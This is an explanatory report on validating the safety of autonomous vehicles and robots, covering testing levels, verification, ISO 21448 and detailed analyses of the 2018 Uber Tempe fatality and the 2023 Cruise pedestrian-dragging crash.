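# Validating the safety of AI systems that operate near people: from component tests to real-world performance

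## Levels of testing and what each can show

Driverless taxis, factory robot arms and humanoid robots all move among people under the control of software, much of which now consists of machine-learning models. Before such a machine goes into service, its developers test its parts, then groups of parts, then the whole machine, in simulation, on private tracks and finally on public streets or working factory floors. Safety validation is the attempt to show, from these tests and from analysis, that the finished machine is safe and fit for its intended use. This is hard because a machine can be dangerous even when its parts work. For example, the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

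Most of these machines run a loop that Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) call "sense-understand-decide-act" in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*. In a driverless car, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply raw data. A perception module turns the data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, a prediction module estimates where each object will go, and a planner picks a path and a speed. Actuators then steer and brake. The loop runs many times a second, and each pass starts from a situation that the car's last action helped create. An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged.

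*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes a scene that involves every stage of the loop. An automated car drives down a straight city street past a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step into the road from between two of them.

### From the bench to the street

A component test, or unit test, checks one part against its own requirement. To test a car's pedestrian detector, engineers run thousands of labelled images through the model and count the misses. If the requirement is to find 99 per cent of adults within 40 metres in daylight, a pass shows that the detector reached that rate on those images. The test does not cover how the car responds after detecting a pedestrian.

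An integration test combines several parts, but not the whole machine in its real setting. *System Verification*, an entry in the systems engineering reference SEBoK, defines the task as checking "every interface and interaction" between the elements. Such a test can reveal, for example, that the detector measures distance from the front bumper while the planner assumes the rear axle, a mismatch that testing each part alone would miss. A pass shows only that the parts worked together in the interactions the tester thought to try.

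Simulation lets engineers test driving software in a closed loop without endangering anyone. On a software-in-the-loop rig, the software runs on an ordinary computer connected to a simulated street, and its braking commands change what the simulated sensors deliver next. A hardware-in-the-loop rig adds the real onboard computer, sometimes with the real brake unit, and runs in real time, so it can reveal late messages and an overloaded processor. What a pass shows depends on what the simulator leaves out. In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton, a safety engineer at Bosch, separates three uses of simulation: modelling the physics of a sensor, feeding synthetic images to the perception software, and feeding the decision software an abstract description of the traffic. In the third use, the planner gets a clean list of objects, so it may handle the parked-car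 scene perfectly and still brake late in a real street, where the perception software detects the pedestrian only intermittently as she emerges.

On a test track, the real car meets a dummy pedestrian. A pass shows that the car's sensors, software, tyres and brakes can together cope with the scene the engineers staged. Burton considers simulation and mathematical proof well suited to conditions already known to cause trouble, but less suited to showing that a car can withstand unknown ones. He therefore holds that some tests with a real vehicle, on a track or on the open road, will always be necessary.

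Testing on the open road usually begins as a supervised field trial, with a trained person aboard who can take over. The car meets real, unscripted pedestrians, but strictly speaking the trial shows how safe the car and its supervisor are together, because the supervisor cuts short the events that would be most informative. If she brakes for a person between parked cars, nobody learns for certain whether the car would have braked.

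None of these levels replaces another. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a proposed UN regulation that would require virtual, track and real-world testing, along with a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

### Verification, validation and hazards without a fault

NASA's systems engineering guidance distinguishes verification, which shows that a product meets every "shall" statement in its requirements, from validation, which shows that it accomplishes its purpose in the environment where people will use it. For example, engineers can verify in an afternoon that a car meets the requirement "The car shall brake from 50 km/h to a standstill within 14 metres on dry asphalt". Validation addresses whether 14 metres is short enough for a street lined with parked cars. Either can happen early or late in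 testing. A team may use a track test only to verify the braking requirement, and NASA encourages validation on models from the earliest design phases, while a wrong requirement is still cheap to correct.

A similar distinction separates two safety standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, where something breaks or malfunctions. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2022), covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken. It attributes these hazards to functional insufficiencies, meaning that either the specification left something out or the electronics as built do not perform well enough for the situation. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and remote operation where it can lead to a hazard.

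*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes sensor faults from performance limits. A radar amplifier that loses gain has a fault. Dirt on the cover of a working radar exposes a performance limit, which falls under ISO 21448. Some cases have elements of both, such as a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside.

In the parked-car scene, Nolte and colleagues locate the hazard in the car's behaviour rather than in a broken part. The car follows its lane at a speed that leaves no time to brake. The functional insufficiency is that the car cannot correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do, which stems from a specification that omits occluded areas. The triggering condition, the circumstance that turns this latent weakness into dangerous behaviour, is the presence of a pedestrian in such an area. Component tests will not find the weakness because no component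 has a requirement about it.

Whether an omission matters depends on where the car drives. Developers therefore define an operational design domain (ODD), the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, the UN draft requires manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users the vehicle will meet. The missing line about people behind parked vans would be a minor gap for a car confined to motorways, but it is a serious one if the ODD covers city streets with parking lanes. In practice the descriptions can be loose, and experts in discussions reported by Troubitsyna and colleagues called the industry's lack of specification and consistency in ODDs a critical issue.

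### From "every part passed" to "the whole is safe"

It is tempting to reason that if every part has passed its test, the machine is safe. The conclusion follows only with four further premises:

- The requirements on the parts are jointly sufficient for a safe whole.
- The interfaces pass on what the next part needs.
- The test conditions match the conditions of use.
- People do not behave differently because the machine is there.

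A set of component requirements can all be met and still not make the car safe. Suppose, using invented but realistic numbers, that the detector must report a pedestrian within 0.2 seconds of her coming into view, prediction and planning may take 0.1 seconds, and the brakes must respond within another 0.2 seconds and then slow the car at 7 metres per second squared. Every part meets its requirement exactly. The stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed, *t* the total delay and *a* the deceleration. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the car travels 6.9 metres during the delay and 13.8 metres while braking, about 20.7 metres in total. If the pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the car hits her at roughly 32 km/h. From 30 km/h it would have stopped in 9.1 metres. The missing requirement is a limit on the car's speed near anything that can hide a person. It applies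 to the car as a whole, and someone has to derive it before dividing it into requirements for the parts.

Interface failures are harder to notice. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. The lander was most probably lost because its legs produced spurious sensor signals, as was normal, when they unfolded during the descent. The software engineers had been told that such a signal meant touchdown, so their program shut down the engines as specified while the spacecraft was still above the surface. In the driverless car, the weak interface is the object list. An empty space behind a van can mean that nobody is there or that the sensors can't see there. If the list doesn't record which, the planner can't slow down only when the view is blocked.

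Developers need evidence that test conditions match conditions of use. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether a lidar detector still meets its performance target when a threshold chosen on data from one condition is used unchanged in another. The paper treats the target as binding in every condition of the operational design domain (ODD). The same problem arises with simulation. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a project on a robot arm meant to grasp space debris, with 20 requirements, including ones on collision avoidance and grip force. Requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation ran into hardware limits when the team moved to a physical testbed.

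The assumption about how people will behave is the easiest to overlook because tests on recorded data cannot check it. People in recordings of ordinary traffic are reacting to human drivers. Pedestrians who learn that a driverless car always yields may step out sooner, and others may hesitate without a driver to make eye contact with. Farrell and colleagues also describe a robot that hands table legs to a human co-worker only when the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure are all right. All three can depend on how much the person trusts the robot. Measuring the size of such effects requires observing real people near the real machine.

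### Leveson's argument

Leveson makes a more general argument, which begins by separating safety from reliability. Reliability is the probability that a thing satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, while safety is the absence of accidents. Neither implies the other. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while releasing toxins, and a system with unreliable parts can be safe if every failure leaves it in a harmless state. When the Mars Polar Lander was lost, its legs and software had both met their requirements. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, in contrast to the component failure accidents on which engineers have traditionally concentrated.

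Studying a system through its parts assumes that the parts operate independently, that each behaves the same on the bench as in the assembly, and that their interactions are simple enough to treat separately. Many physical systems meet these conditions, but software-heavy machines with many feedback loops often do not. Leveson concludes that safety is an emergent property. It arises from the relations between parts and their surroundings and has no meaning at the level of a single part, so nobody can tell whether a plant is safe by inspecting one valve. Engineers should instead state constraints on the whole system, such as "the engines stay on until the spacecraft reaches the ground", and design the interactions to enforce them.

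This means that component results alone can't show that a system is safe. Engineers can still reason from parts to whole if they have a sound model of the interactions and the setting, and they do attempt this. Leveson (2026) writes in *Safety-III* that "Safety depends on context, while reliability does not," though a footnote in the earlier book concedes that heat or magnetic interference can affect a part's reliability. That exception is minor for a valve, but the claim about reliability is harder to sustain for learned components. A pedestrian detector's miss rate can shift with rain, darkness and the clothes people wear, so even the component's own score means little without knowing where the car will drive.

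### Learned parts and learned wholes

Engineers cannot write a complete specification for a pedestrian detector, as they can for a brake, because nobody can state in advance which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Developers therefore train the detector on examples and use labelled test images in place of the missing specification. If none of those images shows a person half hidden by a van, the test score does not measure how well the detector handles that case. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between the engineer's understanding of the task, in terms of people and roads, and the features of the data on which the model's decisions rest.

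Neural networks are so strongly nonlinear that a slight change to the input can alter the output a great deal, as Nolte and colleagues note, so a pass on one image gives limited assurance about a very similar one. By contrast, an engineer who has tested a beam at two loads can usually say something about the loads in between. For conventional hardware and software, engineers also have fault models, which are tested theories of how things go wrong that help them decide where to look. Troubitsyna and colleagues find no comparable theory for learned models.

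Nolte and colleagues do not attribute all of this to AI. A car programmed entirely by hand would also fail if its developers forgot to account for hidden pedestrians, because the open street is what makes the specification incomplete. They are right about that case. With machine learning, though, even a perfect requirement, such as "respond to occluded pedestrians", has to be taught through training data, and nobody can read the finished network to check that the model learned it.

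Some developers now train one network end to end, from sensor data to a planned path or to steering and braking. This avoids the information loss that occurs at hand-designed interfaces, such as when a planner receives only a list of objects. It also removes intermediate outputs that testers could inspect. If a modular car fails to slow beside parked vans, engineers can check the object list, then the predictions, then the plan, to find the stage that went wrong. An end-to-end network may not produce an object list. Developers can train it to output one, but the steering might not depend on that list.

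Testing then moves to the behaviour of the whole controller. *When and How Severely* (2026) tests a vision-language-action model, a network that links images and language to driving actions. It sets a separate limit on sensor noise for each driving scenario and caps the share of severe failures. A single noise limit for all six scenarios was needlessly strict in four of them. Mean error in the planned path was also a poor measure of risk, because two disturbances can have the same mean error even if one causes mostly mild deviations and the other mostly severe ones.

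### What component tests are still good for

Component tests are still the cheapest way to find out that something is wrong. A detector that misses one in five adults in daylight is unfit for a city car, and engineers can establish that without track time. Burton quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and both halves of the remark deserve equal weight. Component tests are also repeatable. After every software change, engineers can run the same hundred thousand images overnight and see what got worse, and when a score drops, they know which component to examine.

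Simulation, analysis and component tests may be the only practical choice for rare or dangerous situations. Burton assigns such situations to these methods and leaves to real-world driving the problems that occur often or that emerge from all the components together. Researchers can sometimes mathematically verify components that have a narrow and precise task, as well as test them. Troubitsyna and colleagues report successful experiments in verifying decision-making and path-planning components this way, though they doubt that the same will become feasible for neural networks.

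*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), which maps 262 papers on validating AI systems that act over many steps, similarly argues that such systems strain the assumptions behind unit and integration tests but that those tests remain necessary. Any calculation about the whole machine also depends on the error rates these tests measure. An engineer who wants to know how often a car will fail to stop for someone who steps out between parked vehicles needs to know, among much else, how often and for how long the detector misses a person who is only partly visible.

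## Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian detected 5.6 seconds before impact and not avoided

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental automated driving system (ADS) struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit by street lights. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing the car on an 11.2-mile (18 km) loop that its fleet had driven about 50,000 times, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

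The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. Technicians had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 m) away. Under ISO 21448, the problem was a functional insufficiency, mostly at the interface between the software that detected objects and the software that predicted their paths.

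### The last 5.6 seconds

The perception software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. The prediction software then estimated the object's path from its tracking history, the series of places where the sensors had already located it, and from a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane.

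According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, when an object's class changed, the prediction software stopped using its tracking history and started again from the new class and current position. The software assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was already in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could extrapolate from the speed of someone it had continuously classed as a pedestrian.

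| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
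| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The radar estimated the woman's speed when it first detected her. When the lidar registered an unknown object 0.4 seconds later, the software treated it as new and had no speed for it. The woman was walking across the left lane, but from then on, whenever the software kept the same label for her long enough to build up some history, it predicted that she would travel along the lane with the traffic, as a car or a bicycle would.

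The sensors had recorded enough to show this. Judging by the lane widths that the NTSB gives, she covered roughly 9 metres in the 5.6 seconds, which is a brisk walking pace. Even a crude extrapolation from a few successive positions would probably have shown her path leading into the car's lane. But each time the system changed its label for her, it stopped using her earlier positions, so the prediction software had only her latest position and a tentative label.

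According to the NTSB's later analysis, the ADS could identify pedestrians outside crosswalks but did not assume they would cross there, and it never identified this one. If it had labelled her correctly and consistently, it might have predicted the crossing from her speed. A less careful earlier passage in the report attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to the lack of a crosswalk. That passage encourages the summary people sometimes give of the crash, that the software could not recognise a pedestrian outside a crosswalk.

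### Room to stop

The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet (74 m) from the point of collision, travelling at 44.8 mph (20 m/s). Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², although police tests showed the car could average about 9 m/s² on that road. It had also limited how quickly braking could build up (jerk) to 5 m/s³.

At a constant 7 m/s², the stopping distance is *v*²/2*a* = 20²/14, or about 29 metres. The jerk limit lengthens this because braking takes 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. During that time the car covers *vt* − *jt*³/6, where *j* is the jerk, or about 26 metres, and slows to 15.1 m/s. It then needs another 16 metres to stop. The total is about 42 metres, which leaves 32 metres, or 1.6 seconds of travel, for any delay in the computers and brakes.

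The car did not brake for her because none of the paths the software predicted for her crossed the car's own. It slowed slightly, but only because it was approaching an intersection where it was due to turn right. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 28 metres from her when the software first placed her partly in its lane, 1.5 seconds before impact. Stopping within both limits would then have taken about 40 metres. The software instead planned to steer around her on the right, treating her as a stationary object. She was walking in that direction, and within 0.3 seconds the plan was no longer possible.

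### Why the car still did not brake hard

Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. The ADS recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and began what Uber called action suppression. It withheld braking for one second to give the software time to recheck the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to.

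If the hazard remained after that second, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed, but only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, because Uber had not designed the ADS to brake hard only to make a crash less severe. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

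Uber's system could brake quite hard, but its rules did not allow this once a crash had become unavoidable, when a lower speed might still have saved a life. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* summarises the NTSB's early account, which instead reported Uber's statement that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control.

Rough calculations that ignore latency suggest that the gentle build-up of braking mattered as much as the one-second suppression, and that the late prediction mattered more than either. When suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman, based on the recorded speeds. Braking at once within both limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because the brakes would still have been building up force. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted later, it would have been about 23 mph.

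The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre could be reasonable in a developmental system that was bound to raise false alarms. But it objected to combining that suppression with the rule against braking to reduce harm, when few other safeguards remained.

### The safeguard that Uber switched off

The car came with Volvo's City Safety system, which could warn a driver of a pedestrian ahead and brake automatically, but it shut down whenever Uber's ADS was engaged. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between the systems' commands.

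After the crash, Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded, using 20 variations in the woman's walking speed and angle. The system issued a warning 2.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before it. Without driver input, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 runs because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

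Volvo was testing its own product, and it assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. City Safety's pedestrian function was also rated only up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed at that point. But a physical test supports the general result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 of the same model year at the Tempe car's speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The NTSB reports that the XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

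Uber's sensors registered the woman at 107 metres, while Volvo's simulation of its City Safety system assumed detection at 50 metres. City Safety would have done better with less notice because it would have treated her as someone on a collision course. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote that Volvo's system was "better able to detect a pedestrian" in these circumstances, which is true only in the sense that it would have identified her as a pedestrian.

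### The operator as a component

With City Safety off and hard braking restricted, Uber relied on the operator to take over in time in an emergency. She had to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake. The ADS gave no alert when action suppression began, and an operator who waited for its warning would have had 0.2 seconds to respond. The safeguard therefore worked only if she noticed the hazard before the software acted on it.

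An attentive operator probably could have avoided the crash. Four days later, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet (194 m). The officer had the advantage of looking for her, but investigators also found that the street was much brighter than it looked in the widely seen dashcam video. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to detect the woman and begin to respond.

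The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the centre console, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and did not look up until about 1 second before.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then had the driver do both jobs, using a tablet to record events. Uber said that the tablet had simplified the work and that the change let it run more test cars. Some employees had safety concerns about the change, according to a New York Times story cited by Fortune (2018). A second person might have noticed the pedestrian or discouraged the driver from watching television.

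Uber had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Nine lost their jobs and the other nine received more training. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. She had driven the loop 73 times in autonomous mode and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

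The NTSB named as the probable cause the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because she was distracted by her phone. It listed three contributing factors, all of which it traced to Uber's poor safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency (the decline in a person's monitoring of a system that seldom fails). The board also cited the pedestrian's impairment by drugs, her crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

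Naming the operator first fairly identifies what would most easily have prevented this crash, but it is less useful for preventing the next one. The NTSB itself reviewed research showing that people are very poor at watching automation for rare failures, and *Uber ATG Safety Report* (2018), a commentary on Uber's later safety plans, notes that the job gets harder as the automation improves. Uber still assumed that a person would do this job reliably, and it seldom checked. *Uber declares itself devoted to safety* (2018) likewise puts the main failure in the safety-driver arrangements, including the lack of an alert for an inattentive driver. It argues that, since no developer has a perfect car, the case for returning to the road should rest on the quality of the people and systems that catch the car's mistakes.

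### Tests that could pass and a test that would fail

Most parts of the car could have passed individual tests. The radar detected an object at long range. The prediction software worked as designed when it returned a path along the traffic lane for a vehicle or bicycle in that lane. The suppression timer ran for one second, and the brakes were sound.

The classifier is the doubtful part, because it never labelled the woman correctly. A test set with enough people pushing bicycles at night might have revealed this weakness. But every classifier makes some mistakes, and a score that counts wrong labels image by image does not measure how a change of label affects the next module. Inferring from component tests that the whole system is safe requires four premises, and the one about interfaces failed most clearly here.

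An integration test of perception and prediction could have exposed the flaw without a car. Engineers could take the recorded positions of someone crossing a road, switch the label between vehicle, bicycle and "other" every few tenths of a second, and require the predicted path to keep crossing the road. Uber's software would have failed at the first switch. A track test could then have checked the whole car by having it approach at 45 mph at night while a dummy pushed a bicycle across an unmarked stretch of road. To pass, the car would have to start braking at least 42 metres away. Simulation with a clean object list would have missed the problem because the labels in such a list do not keep changing.

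Uber had the means to test its software before deployment. In *Inside a Self-driving Uber*, a 2018 conference talk, Ranney, who worked on simulation systems for this purpose, discusses how the company tested new software before putting it on the fleet. The company also knew that pedestrians jaywalked. Its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and it trained them on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Yet the software still had no goal to assign to a jaywalking pedestrian.

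After the crash, Uber's internal audit recommended a larger set of track tests. It also recommended that the company "consistently require" cars to pass track and offline tests before road testing, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. The word "consistently" implies that Uber had not always done this. In WardsAuto's *Uber Improves ‘Safety Culture’ in Aftermath of Fatal AV Accident* (2019), Uber's head of safety, Nat Beuse, defended the earlier programme by saying that the internal review contradicted the perception that "we were doing something way crazy", but the recommendation on testing makes his defence hard to accept in full.

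The 50,000 trips around the loop were a poor substitute because they would have exposed the fault only if the system had kept changing its classification of a person on a collision course and the operator had not braked first.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped road testing the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. The prediction software now kept an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's collision avoidance could stay on, and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command took priority.

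Uber also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. It set up a separate safety department, and by June 2019 it was developing a safety case, according to Kenner's (2019) slides in *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop*.

At the NTSB's request, Uber reran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber concluded that the car would have avoided her. This is good evidence that the company had fixed the fault behind this crash, but because the engineers knew the case when they changed the software, it is little evidence of how the car would handle other unusual pedestrians. Uber also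 reported that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms at speeds up to 25 mph, but it had not tested this at 45 mph, the speed for which it had thought suppression necessary.

No US safety standard required automatic emergency braking, so switching off Volvo's system broke no federal rule. Arizona did not require companies to submit an application to test with an operator aboard, and it still did not when the NTSB finished its investigation. In letters sent in December 2019, the NTSB (2019) asked the state to require a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and to have experts review it before any test car received a permit. It also asked the federal road safety regulator to make developers' voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory and to evaluate them.

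## San Francisco, 2023: a pedestrian dragged by a vehicle with no fault found

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, ran over a woman in San Francisco whom another car had just thrown into its lane. The robotaxi's worst error came after the impact, unlike the fatal errors in Tempe five years earlier. It stopped, then drove forward again and dragged her 20 feet (6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

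Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports, though Exponent's was heavily redacted. Exponent identified no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman, a vehicle-safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) and drew safety lessons that neither report was meant to provide.

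### Seventeen seconds

The robotaxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, the woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, apparently because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
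|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses continuous track of her | About 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
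| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | It begins to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| +8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The software had tracked the woman correctly for more than half a minute before the Nissan hit her. For the last two seconds, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but it checked only whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's route.

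### Whether the robotaxi could have stopped

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the woman completely only if the software had ordered braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in the lane at that moment, so the software would have needed to react instantly. It took about half a second to respond, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman stresses that physics did not rule out stopping in time. He allows that a real system may need some reaction time, but adds that even a slightly faster response would probably have reduced the harm.

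The robotaxi had a more realistic chance of avoiding the pedestrian when the Nissan hit her, 2.1 seconds before that deadline. Judging by the recorded speeds, if it had begun braking half a second after that first crash, it would have stopped roughly 13 metres short of where it hit her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the first crash. The conclusion fits a human driver better, since Exponent allowed a person 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, plus just over a second to brake.

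Koopman also objects that the robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane. The software correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane before the car arrived. But the extra speed left less time to deal with anything unexpected, and it may have broken a California rule on slowing for pedestrians in crosswalks.

### A run-over recorded as a side impact

When Cruise's collision detection software registered an impact, it used the object's last tracked position to work out which part of the car had made contact. Just before the robotaxi hit her, the woman was lying so close to its front that the lidar sensors used for this tracking could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

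Because the software misjudged the frontal impact as a side impact, it ordered an "outermost lane stop", a manoeuvre meant to take the car out of traffic, instead of an emergency stop. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept its position as a suitable stopping place. Exponent named the misjudged impact as the root cause of the second movement and the map error as a contributing factor. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite the misjudged impact.

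Better labelling of the woman as a pedestrian would not, by itself, have prevented this, because Cruise's collision software also had to locate her. The software treated every object other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle, so Cruise had avoided Uber's mistake of dismissing unknown objects.

The woman's feet and lower legs stayed visible in one camera's side view throughout the dragging, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Koopman infers that the training data lacked pictures of legs sticking out from under the car, and argues that recognising the legs could have prevented the dragging.

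### What "no fault" covered

Exponent inspected the car and reviewed its maintenance history. Technicians had cleaned a camera that morning after the car signaled that it needed recalibration, and calibration tests showed that the problem was gone. The car's software for detecting malfunctions in critical parts had not reported a degraded state just before the crash.

Koopman concludes that developers must account for functional insufficiencies as well as defects in how they built the system. The collision software followed its rules, but those rules allowed the car to start moving based on an unreliable estimate of a person's position.

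Exponent's finding also does not establish that nothing was wrong. The firm relied on material from Cruise, did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software, and excluded the company's wider safety systems from its review. Smith notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm is known for working with defendants and that the redactions hide even the number of cameras on the car. The mislabelled lane edge was plainly a map error, even though Exponent did not count it as a software fault. Cruise itself called the unwanted pullover a defect when it recalled the software.

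A mistaken fault report probably prevented worse injuries. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the woman's body made one wheel turn out of step with the others, and the car flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor, which triggered a stop. Otherwise, the pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m).

### When pulling over is the wrong response

A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that an automated driving system is designed to reach when it cannot or should not continue. Koopman points out that the stop is supposed to reduce the risk of a crash, but that despite the name, nobody has to show it carries the lowest possible risk in the circumstances.

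Pulling over is often a good way to reach this state. If another car scrapes a robotaxi's door, staying in the lane could cause a second crash or block an ambulance. San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis obstructing roads and emergency scenes. Koopman suspects that this criticism influenced Cruise's design, though the published reports do not establish this.

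Suppose engineers test the pullover by giving the software a report that another car has hit the robotaxi's side. The robotaxi moves to a clear space and stops without touching anything, so it passes. This is useful evidence about the manoeuvre. But because the engineers supplied the report, the test does not show how often the collision software will report a side impact when a person is under the front bumper. If that happens, the robotaxi will drag the person further even if it carries out the pullover correctly.

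The published reports do not describe how Cruise tested its pullover, but they quote notes that staff prepared to explain it to regulators the next morning. According to the notes, the system had detected a minor collision, "so design response is a permissible lane pullover." The design was flawed because it let the car start moving without first establishing that nobody was underneath.

A car that stays put when it could safely move may block a lane for a few minutes, but one that moves when it should stay put can kill someone. Koopman therefore argues that a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be under it. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

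### The "insane hypothetical"

The day after the crash, Cruise staff met officials from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. In a message afterwards, one participant complained that the officials seemed to expect the car to predict another driver's hit-and-run and brake accordingly. In the exchange Luu transcribes, Cruise's head of global government affairs said the DMV tended to ask "insane hypotheticals", and Cruise's deputy general counsel agreed. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive, reportedly called the crash an "edge case" (an extremely rare event). He and the chief operating officer decided not to ground the fleet.

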